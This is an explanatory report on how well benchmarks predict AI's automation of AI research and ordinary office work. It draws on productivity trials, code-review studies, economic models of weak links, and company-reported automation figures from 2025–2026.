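AI research deserves more attention the stronger the loop is, and this doesn't require a runaway loop. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, part of the growth in software efficiency comes from outside inputs, such as newly hired researchers, and part comes from earlier gains in software. With training compute fixed and the three quantities constant, this gives

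growth = growth from outside inputs + G × growth

so steady growth is 1 / (1 − G) times what it would be without the loop.

| Strength of the loop, G | Software growth, compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.6, using the 9% estimate | 2.5 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 1 or more | No steady rate, because growth keeps accelerating |

If G is 0.2, a forecaster loses little by treating AI research as one skill among many. If G is 0.8, a small further rise in it would matter more for future office scores than almost any result an office benchmark could show today. The case for using AI research as a leading indicator therefore depends on G, which nobody has measured well, and on how far the gains spread to other work.

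A high score on an AI research benchmark isn't enough to determine G. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) shows that the effect of AI on research depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks slow research down. In the strictest case, every project needs all tasks in fixed proportions. Research would then go twice as fast if AI did half of the tasks instantly and for free, and ten times as fast if it did 90% of them. Better performance on tasks that AI already does cheaply would add almost nothing, so benchmarks of AI research are most informative when they test the work that still needs people, such as choosing what to study.

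The pace of AI progress doesn't reveal G either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that a loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without such a loop, for example because companies buy more chips. The faster rise that METR found in the scores of Anthropic's models is consistent with a strong loop but doesn't prove that there is one.

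Better estimates would need data that AI companies have but mostly don't publish. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how fast software efficiency grows inside the companies, how research spending is divided between staff, experiments and AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. To find out how much compute limits research, a company could give its teams random amounts of staff and compute, but this would be expensive. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

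## From task scores to whole jobs

The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much AI helps researchers at work, which benchmark scores don't directly measure. In 2025, soon after reporting that AI could complete software tasks that take people an hour or two, METR found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI than without it. METR (2025) worried that readers would conclude that AI tools weren't useful in general. The two results are compatible because the benchmark tested AI alone on self-contained tasks, while the programmers were working on large projects they already knew well.

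### Experienced programmers with and without AI

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

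The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of nearly 40%.

Screen recordings showed that the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more instructing the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues think the AI's unreliability, the size of the projects and the programmers' own expertise all probably contributed, but they call the evidence on causes speculative. They also think AI could help a lot on small new projects. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed earlier company trials with 4,867 developers and found that those with an AI autocomplete tool finished 26% more tasks.

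METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. Those ten took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new programmers took an estimated 4% less time (confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these estimates unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people running several AI agents at once had trouble recording their time. The true saving is probably larger than measured, but nobody knows by how much. The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to today's tools, and METR has no reliable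 replacement for it.

### What a list of tasks leaves out

Lists of the tasks in a job leave out some parts of the work. A staff writer at Epoch AI found one such part while trying to get AI agents to do three pieces of real work, as *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes. The first was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with over forty parameters. Claude Code made a working page, but many of its predictions were wrong and some features were missing. The second was to write an article from supplied survey data. After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, the writer still preferred to start over.

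The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter and the website, which takes a person about two hours of tedious copying and formatting. Claude struggled even to copy the text. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, moved the main text but made up the footnotes. Few people designing a test for writers would think to include this task, even though the article can't be published without it.

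The writer gave AI even odds of managing the website by late 2027, the publishing by mid-2028 and the article by around the end of 2028. This is one person's judgement of three tasks, with less than an hour of effort on each, and much stronger models have come out since February 2026. But the writer assessed whether the output was good enough to use in practice, which most benchmarks don't measure.

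Other work depends on knowledge that people have never written down. The programmers in METR's first trial reported that AI didn't use important unwritten knowledge about their projects, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. A benchmark can't easily reproduce this, because the facts needed for a task have to be somewhere in the files provided, even if they're mixed in with hundreds of irrelevant ones. A company could write down more of its knowledge, but that also takes time.

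Coordination is also missing from most tests. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, note that GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents all give the AI a single request and grade a single set of outputs. Real projects often involve several exchanges to work out what the client wants. A designer may find halfway through a brochure that the sales and legal departments disagree about what it should promise, and someone has to get them to agree. Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI scored almost perfectly on these benchmarks, it would not replace professionals, who would instead delegate tasks to it and check its work.

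### Checking the work and paying for mistakes

Suppose AI takes over tasks that fill 32 hours, or 80%, of a worker's 40-hour week. If she spends four hours checking its output, the same work takes her 12 hours, including the eight hours of tasks she still does herself. She is then about 3.3 times as fast as before. Her real gain would be smaller, because this leaves out the time she needs to write instructions and redo failed work.

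In general, if AI removes a share *a* of the hours and checking adds back a share *c*, the worker's speed rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − a + c)

| Share of hours AI removes | No checking | Checking adds back 10% | Checking adds back 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 80% | 5.0 times | 3.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 6.7 times | 4.0 times |
| 100% | No limit | 10 times | 5.0 times |

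Most benchmarks provide some evidence about *a* but almost none about *c*. GDPval is an exception. Its average estimates are 109 minutes to review a deliverable and 404 minutes to produce one by hand. At that ratio, checking 32 hours' worth of AI work would take more than eight hours, and the worker would be only 2.4 times as fast.

Checking may also take longer when AI did the work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 code-review conversations, in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for code written by people. But it also cites a finding that many AI-generated changes get no review, which saves time only if the mistakes that get through do little harm.

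Rare mistakes can cost more than the AI saves. Suppose AI saves a firm $100 on every report, but one report in a hundred contains an error that costs $20,000. The errors cost an average of $200 per report, so the firm loses money even though the AI is right 99% of the time. The firm would save money only if fewer than one report in 200 contained such an error.

Benchmarks are too small to rule out rare, disastrous mistakes. If a model makes such a mistake once in a thousand tasks, a test of 220 tasks has about a one-in-five chance of catching one. Epoch AI's writer had a near miss when the agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers. Because such mistakes can be so damaging, a firm will probably keep a person watching long after the AI has become good at the task.

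### Weak links in the economy

A job that consists of many necessary tasks can't go much faster than its slowest parts allow. Economists call these parts weak links. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the idea to the whole US economy. In its model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines once machines are cheaper. The gain comes only after the switch, because the two cost the same at that moment and machines then improve faster than people do.

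Jones and Tonetti first ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share *s* of GDP, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They consider 0.5 the most plausible value.

| Elasticity between tasks | Infinite productivity in software, 2% of GDP | Infinite productivity in all cognitive labour, a third of GDP |
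|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.7% | +14% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% |
| 0.75 | +6% | +238% |

These gains seem very small for infinite productivity, partly because the formula keeps the output of all other tasks fixed. In practice, many people whose work AI took over would look for other jobs. If they raised the output of the remaining tasks by half, the 50% gain in the middle row would become 125%.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy that automates more tasks over time, including those involved in producing new ideas. Growth speeds up for at least 75 years, but slowly. In the January 2026 version of the paper, output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would be without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. The results before the end of the century are almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep 3% of them.

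The figures are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT what share of tasks each industry had automated at different dates, and they call this the weak link in their results. In their March version, they lowered their minimum estimate of how much faster machines have improved than workers from five percentage points a year to three.

A more basic objection is that the simulation bases its pace of automation on the past. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post, mentions a faster scenario by Jones and Tonetti in which annual growth reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, believing that AI will take over tasks sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how seriously each side takes weak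 links.

Weak-link tasks limit growth only until AI can do them too, so the dispute is largely about how soon AI will do so. Benchmarks could help settle the dispute if they covered the tasks AI still fails.

### Work that appears when other work gets cheap

Jobs also take on new tasks as old ones disappear. Computer repair, for example, didn't exist before computers. Jones and Tonetti leave such tasks out and treat every invention as a new way of doing something people have always done. This keeps the model simple but makes it less useful for predicting how a particular job will change.

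Epoch AI's writer gives the example of podcast interviews, which the staff prepare for by thinking up questions in advance. If AI wrote better questions than they could, they would spend more effort on understanding the subject well enough to ask good follow-up questions. Asking those would then be the hard part of the job, although nobody would have thought to test AI on it beforehand.

Some of the new work is worth less than the old. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their speed and the value of what they produced. The median answer was three times for speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question. METR suggests that people take on extra tasks because AI makes them quick to do. A researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard for her data, which would have taken days by hand but isn't very important to the project. Multiplying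 the hours saved by her wage would overestimate what AI contributed.

METR saw the same problem in the records of seven of its own technical staff. Its *exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that the tasks these staff did with Claude Code would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the real gain, which it believes is much lower.

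### More code, fewer extra releases

In June 2025, the head of technology at a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, each active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

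AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is a 1.46-fold rise. Two methods that compare AI users only with people who hadn't started yet gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods miss gains that grow with experience. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact effect remains uncertain.

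They don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request nearly doubled in length. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The increase was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, which is not clearly different from zero. The smaller increase in older repositories fits METR's first trial, in which the projects were ten years old on average.

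The company's reviewers couldn't keep up. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice the load. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments and more often simply approved the change.

The company didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, so there was no sudden drop in quality. But this measure misses slower damage, such as code that nobody on the staff understands. It also doesn't show whether the extra code benefited customers.

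Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked further along the process, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The effects are cumulative, from autocomplete through agents that work alongside the developer to agents that work alone:

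| What the developers produced | Output compared with before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to weak links in the process, where people still have to review the code and decide when to release it. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, so even a large increase in code can't make up for a shortage of people to review and release it.

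More new apps also appeared in app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces studied. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

The 30% may understate useful output, because a release with five new features counts the same as one with a single correction. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use. Still, anyone who judged AI's effect on the software industry by lines of code would vastly overestimate it. A benchmark that grades single programming tasks measures something close to the top row of this table, while customers care about the bottom row.

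### How benchmarks can understate AI

A test can also make AI seem less useful than it is. According to Brand and Burnham, the first runs of the Remote Labor Index gave models only an hour per project, on computers that lacked much of the relevant software. Photoshop and some standard design programs don't run on the operating system the testers used, so the models had to use weaker alternatives. In APEX-Agents, models had to manage 79 tools, many of which only repackaged ordinary programming tools that the models probably know better.

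People also learn how to use AI. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers submitted about 1.5 times as many pull requests three months after they started using AI, and twice as many after nine months. Better models probably contributed to the increase, and the data don't show how much. But a benchmark that runs a model once with fixed instructions doesn't measure whatever a team learns over those nine months.

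Firms can also change the work to suit the AI. Epoch AI's agents failed at copying an article from one website to another, but Epoch AI could write its articles in a format that a simple program publishes to both, so the agent's trouble with the mouse would no longer matter. Benchmarks usually test tasks as people do them now, so they can't measure how much a firm would gain by reorganising. Reorganising takes time and money, though, and some tasks can't change much because a customer or a law requires them.

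### Whether the gap is larger for research

Research arguably has a larger gap between tasks and jobs than ordinary work does. Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Faster experiments don't produce a useful result if the researcher picks the wrong question. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for two papers, but the experts rejected both because the agents had given up on good ideas too early.

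On the other hand, research can tolerate far more failure. The agent at Weco AI made progress even though 92 of its 99 rewrites were no better than what it already had. Much ordinary work, such as payroll, has to be right nearly every time, and its mistakes reach customers, patients or the tax office. Checking also takes little effort when a program can test the result, as it can in some AI research but relatively little office work. The gap may therefore be smaller for improving a training program than for running a payroll, but larger for deciding what a laboratory should study.

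The field studies can't settle this, because nearly all the detailed ones follow programmers, whose work belongs to both groups. METR's survey included 71 researchers, but METR doesn't report whether their gains differed from those of engineers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests showed signs of AI involvement. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such signs throughout the period. The review rate for pull requests with signs of AI was typically eight percentage points lower, but this difference disappeared after the analysis adjusted for how much each contributor submitted.

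Human review fell much less there than at He and colleagues' company. But AI wrote about 90% of that company's pull requests by the end, so the difference may have nothing to do with research. A fair comparison would mean giving the same AI tools to an accounts department and a research team, then counting closed accounts and confirmed findings instead of the hours people believe they saved.

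## Which work AI has taken over first

In March 2025, Erdil and Barnett predicted that AI would automate a large share of ordinary jobs, across many industries, before it could fully take over research. Field measures can test this prediction. Their critics expect AI to take over AI research first. By late November 2026 neither had happened, but AI was doing a good deal of both kinds of work, and some companies had published figures on how much.

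### The tasks of a medical scientist

In their Epoch AI article, Erdil and Barnett think people expect research to be automated early because they picture it as reasoning at a desk. To test this picture, they took the 14 tasks that O*NET lists for medical scientists and guessed which ones AI could do by abstract reasoning alone. They count writing, coding and mathematics as abstract reasoning.

| Importance | Task, shortened | Abstract reasoning alone? |
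|---|---|---|
| 92 | Follow safety procedures for toxic materials | No |
| 91 | Evaluate the effects of drugs, gases and parasites | No |
| 87 | Plan and direct studies of disease | No |
| 87 | Prepare and analyse tissue and cell samples | No |
| 82 | Standardise drug dosages and manufacturing procedures | Yes |
| 78 | Develop medical methods and instruments | No |
| 78 | Teach physicians, students and technicians | Yes |
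| 77 | Study health and physiological processes | No |
| 75 | Publish articles in journals | Yes |
| 75 | Write grant applications | Yes |
| 73 | Investigate how diseases arise and spread | No |
| 70 | Use electron microscopes and similar equipment | No |
| 67 | Confer with health departments and others on safety standards | Yes |
| 60 | Advise physicians, educators and researchers | Yes |

Six of the 14 tasks qualify, or 40% weighted by importance, but only one of the top five does. Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they need abstract reasoning alone, complex computer use or a person on site. They concluded that much of research involves handling physical things, operating software, working with other people and completing long projects. They argue that AI that could do all of this would already have taken over many routine jobs.

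Some of the labels are debatable. Teaching technicians and conferring with health departments count as pure reasoning, though both depend on dealing with people. But the choice of occupation matters more than the labels. Laboratory biologists prepare tissue samples, while AI researchers do nearly all their work on a computer. Retail work, one of the common jobs that Erdil and Barnett contrast with science, also needs someone on site. Their table is good evidence that AI won't soon replace laboratory biologists, but it is little help in judging whether AI will replace AI researchers or bookkeepers first.

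O*NET can't settle that either. Its closest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", whose first listed task is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". As Epoch AI points out, that could describe almost everything an AI engineer does.

The prediction also compares a large share of ordinary jobs with the whole of research, which makes it more likely to come true. Suppose that in 2028 AI does 95% of AI research tasks and 15% of office tasks. By 2031 it does 40% of office tasks, but people still do the last 5% of the research. The prediction would have come true, even though AI did a much larger share of AI research than of office work the whole time. Comparing the shares of each kind of work that AI does at the same date is more informative.

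### Reasons to expect AI research first

One reason to automate AI research before other work is that AI researchers are expensive. If an agent costs $60 to do an hour's worth of work, it saves money when it replaces a researcher who costs $400 an hour, but not a bookkeeper who costs $35. This reason has weakened as agents have become cheaper, because the main expense in much office work is now checking the result. Salaries would matter more if chips became so scarce that companies had to choose which work to give their agents.

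Critics of the prediction also point out that research tolerates failed attempts better than surgery or payroll does. Few rules prevent AI from doing this work either, since no law requires a licensed professional to approve a training experiment, as one must sign an audit or a prescription. This makes AI research easier to automate than medicine or accounting in this respect, but brochure design doesn't need a licensed professional's approval either.

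AI companies also know their own work better than anyone else's. They have complete records of their code and experiments, and their staff can judge whether an agent did a task well. To automate insurance claims, they would have to buy records and hire experts.

The 2025 blog post *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* says that every serious laboratory is trying to automate AI research and has little reason yet to automate anything else, except to raise capital or earn money. It predicts that AI research will become automated fairly steadily, while teachers and fiction writers will see little change for a while and then a lot at once. It also predicts that for a year or two, public models will perform well below their potential on tasks unrelated to AI research, because the best engineers will not be working on them.

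If this is right, low scores on office benchmarks are poor evidence that office automation is far off. But AI companies have a strong financial reason to train models for their customers' work. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have also risen quickly since 2025, which suggests that AI companies aren't neglecting this work.

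The post makes a more specific prediction, which has partly held up. It lists research tasks that laboratories could automate early because examples are plentiful and results are easy to grade, such as monitoring experiments and fixing minor problems when launching them. OpenAI's agents monitor training runs well but are much worse at launching them.

### Measures of automation inside a laboratory

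This dispute is about which work AI has actually taken over, but benchmarks show only what it could do. Chan and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Some are tests and staff surveys, but the most useful ones for this question come from a company's ordinary records.

| Metric | Sign of automation | What else could cause or hide it |
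|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time, from tracking software | Less time writing code and running experiments, more time instructing AI and checking its work | New company priorities, or thinking done away from the screen |
| Number of researchers | Fewer people for the same research | Funding, strategy, or AI that makes each researcher worth more |
| Use of computing power | A larger share for the company's own agents, compared with its customers' use | More efficient models, or changes in customer demand |
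| Capital share of research spending | A rising share for compute | Larger training runs or dearer chips |
| Actions AI may take without approval | AI may launch training runs or change production code by itself | Exceptions to the rules, or approval that people give without looking |

The capital share is compute costs divided by all research spending. If a lab spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on staff and everything else, its capital share is 80%. If chip prices then rise by 50% and nothing else changes, the share rises to 86%, even though AI has not taken over any more work.

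Headcount is also hard to interpret because, before full automation, AI can make each researcher more productive, which gives a company a reason to hire more of them. Chan and colleagues therefore expect that headcount could stay high or even grow as long as some part of the work still needs people. They recommend using the metrics together but warn that most record automation only after it has happened. If one human task is holding up all the others, automating it might barely change the metrics while greatly speeding up research.

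Epoch AI's list of more than sixty AI-research tasks complements these metrics, because it shows which parts of the work AI does. The list has six categories for different parts of the research cycle. One of these, running things, includes monitoring training runs, maintaining clusters of chips and keeping finished models available to users. Epoch AI split a task in two if AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times, then rated each task:

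| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example with looking things up |
| 2 | Assists, while a person does most of the work and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates, doing large pieces under close direction |
| 4 | Leads, doing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises |
| 5 | Works autonomously, with little or no human involvement |

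Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. Its list also describes how people do research today, and some of these tasks may disappear instead of being automated. For example, AI agents that can share results directly may not need a memo on the main findings. No similar list is widely used for accounts departments or law firms, so most comparisons with ordinary work have to use other kinds of measures.

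### What Google, Anthropic and OpenAI report

Companies publish the share of code that AI writes more often than any other figure. Chan and colleagues cite an earnings call in early 2026 that put it at 50% of new code at Google. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* later puts Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at 75% or more. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives 80% for Anthropic, and the company's filing for its stock-market listing in October gives more than 90% of contributions in September.

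Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that the filing doesn't specify whether a "contribution" is a line, a change or a set of changes, or how much of the code is used without human edits. Anthropic acknowledges that no outside party has verified several of its operating metrics. The figures also serve as advertising for the coding tool Anthropic sells.

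Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it doesn't show that people have stopped doing nine-tenths of their former work. According to the filing, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, when people wrote nearly all of it. If people wrote a tenth of the 2026 code, they would be writing 4.5 times as much as in 2024, but if they wrote 1%, they would be writing less than half as much. "Over 90%" allows for either, so the figure mainly shows that AI has added an enormous amount of code.

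Extra code also does not translate directly into research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from an earlier figure showing that Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In all the models he tried, coding agents more than doubled researchers' output if the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a rough guess of 1.55 times for Anthropic's staff, well below the fourfold gain the staff had reported.

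For its R&D Automation Index, which measures more than code, Anthropic uses its models to examine internal records, including Slack messages, and rates its research work on Epoch AI's scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work that Claude "leads" (level 4) rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the measured work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

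The rise from 1% to 26% probably overstates how much more Claude can do, because a piece of work counts only once it reaches level 4, and many pieces can cross that line at about the same time. If the degree of automation varies across tasks in a bell curve of constant width, the August figures fit an average level of about 3.7 and the February figure an average of about 2.8. That is still a fast rise, at nearly one level in six months.

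Anthropic acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such an index and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A model might rate work as "led by Claude" because the records describe Claude's work at length but omit a decision that two researchers made over lunch.

METR's outside review of Anthropic in November gives some support for the index, in which most work is at level 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff told METR that research there advances mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous AI contributions, though there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. In an earlier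 review, METR (2026) had asked Anthropic for larger surveys with more detailed answer options.

The review is still hard to check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help other developers go faster. He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

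OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself, and its data on shorter tasks are less impressive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successes by OpenAI's agents on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. If that was still true in October, when the success rate was 35%, the agents finished fewer than 18% of these tasks without help. Such a system could still be useful but would need a lot of supervision.

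Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. But in the figures OpenAI has published since then, its agents became clearly better at tasks that take several hours, though barely more reliable on short ones. Naam's interpretation is therefore more useful as an argument against handing research over to AI than as evidence that AI isn't improving at it.

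### Engineers, lawyers and accounts clerks at one company

Anthropic has published some of the best evidence for comparing research with ordinary work, because its departments all have access to the same models. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* summarises a company report that tracked output per employee from December 2025 to May 2026:

| Measure | Output in May 2026, compared with December 2025 |
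|---|---|
| Code commits per engineer | 5.1 times |
| Data queries per scientist | 3.1 times |
| Contracts processed per legal employee | 3.1 times |
| Deals closed per salesperson | 1.7 times |
| Hires per recruiter | 1.4 times |
| Invoices processed per accounts-payable employee | 1.4 times |

Technical work shows larger gains, but the gap is smaller than it seems. Demirer and colleagues found that commits rise much faster than releases of finished software, so the engineers' useful output probably rose by much less than fivefold. Similarly, a data query doesn't necessarily produce a finding, whereas a processed contract is close to something the company needs. AI may well have helped the lawyers as much as the scientists.

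The low figures for recruiters and accounts clerks don't prove that AI is bad at their work. Conventional software may already have handled much of the invoicing, and a clerk can't process more invoices than suppliers send. Growth also raises some of these figures without AI, since a salesperson closes more deals when demand for the product is rising fast.

The difference between departments is larger when measured in hours. By August, agents directed by employees were working about six times as many hours as the employees, and 19 times as many in the research organisations. But an agent can run experiments all night without producing anything useful, so its hours measure how much work people have delegated, not how valuable the results were.

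Headcount and spending, two of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose, give conflicting evidence about automation at Anthropic. The company grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, which doesn't look like automation. But according to Business Standard, the value of its own use of Claude overtook its monthly staff costs in April. That comparison exaggerates the shift because it values Claude at customer prices and leaves out employees' stock, which can be a large part of pay at such a company. It also covers every department, so it doesn't measure the capital share of research.

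Changes in whom Anthropic hires may be more revealing. Junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of its technical hires, and about a third of machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the workforce over a year, as sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. One reason is that other staff now write some of their own software. A sales representative, for example, used AI to build a dashboard and a sales pipeline in three to four hours. AI's coding skills, which laboratories developed partly for research, made her ordinary work easier too.

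### Adoption in the wider economy

Automation has gone less far outside the laboratories. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI in the US Census Bureau's business survey rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

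These percentages can't be compared with Anthropic's 90% or 26%, which are shares of work, because a firm may count as using AI if one employee drafts letters with it. Even for code, the share depends heavily on which code is counted. Claude Code accounts for 4.5% of public commits on GitHub, The Next Web reports, compared with over 90% of contributions at Anthropic. Other AI tools also write code on GitHub, but a gap this large shows that AI use at one laboratory can differ greatly from AI use in programming generally.

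Usage data show which tasks people give to AI, but not how much of a job it does. In early 2025, 37.2% of queries to Claude were in computer and mathematical fields, mostly software engineering, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). People worked with Claude in 57% of uses and had it do the task directly in 43%. Programmers may like Claude more than other people do, so its usage data probably overstate software's share of all AI use.

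People have since begun using coding tools for other work. Anthropic classified Claude Code sessions by purpose and found that 56% were for writing, fixing or testing code, 17% for operating software, 14% for planning or exploring, and 13% for producing analysis or prose. Some of the last group is presumably ordinary office work.

Anthropic has also estimated how much of each occupation Claude can do, weighting tasks by their importance and by how often Claude succeeds at them. It found that Claude could do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. Data entry is routine office work and database architecture is technical, so whether a job consists of handling structured data may matter more than whether it is ordinary work or research.

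Companies still spend little on AI for each office worker. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that companies spend an average of less than $75 a month on each user of Claude's business product who doesn't code. That would pay for about ten long tasks a month, at about $7 for an attempt at a DAYJOB healthcare task. Most of these employees probably use AI for short requests and don't hand over large parts of their jobs.

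Layoffs because of AI also seem rare so far, though hiring has changed. For its report *Working with AI* (23 November 2026), Anthropic interviewed 58 of its customers, from dentists' offices to hedge funds. HeadTopics' Japanese summary of the report says employees had lost their jobs to automation at only two, though five said they had dismissed people who refused to use AI. About two-thirds had hired less because of AI, nine had cut outsourcing, and ten had hired more. Companies that agree to an interview with their AI supplier aren't a random sample, and they may not want to talk about layoffs. But if the pattern is typical, unemployment figures would miss much of the early effect, because people who were never hired aren't counted as layoffs.

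Research outside AI doesn't seem to be ahead of office work. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March. While 81% had tried chatbots in their research, only 20% had adopted coding agents, which can write and run an analysis by themselves. Social scientists work mostly at computers, so the need for laboratory equipment can't explain the low adoption of coding agents.

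### How the prediction has done so far

Taken literally, Erdil and Barnett's prediction is still undecided, because AI hasn't fully taken over research anywhere or replaced a large share of the general workforce.

Partial automation has probably gone further in AI research at the leading laboratories than in most office work. The evidence comes largely from one company's measurements of itself, but METR's review is broadly consistent with them, and AI researchers delegate much more work to agents than most office workers do. This is evidence against the idea that ordinary work would lead throughout. It is much weaker evidence against the claim about research in general, because the main example for that claim was medicine and social scientists have been slow to adopt agents.

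Much of the lead is in software, which both sides can claim. Erdil and Barnett class IT with the common jobs, so they could count the rapid automation of programming in their favor. The rest of AI research is largely deciding what to test, designing experiments and interpreting results. The evidence that AI has taken over this work is no stronger than the evidence that it has taken over contracts or data entry. Anthropic could make the comparison much clearer by publishing its index separately for each of Epoch AI's six categories and rating its legal and finance departments on the same scale.

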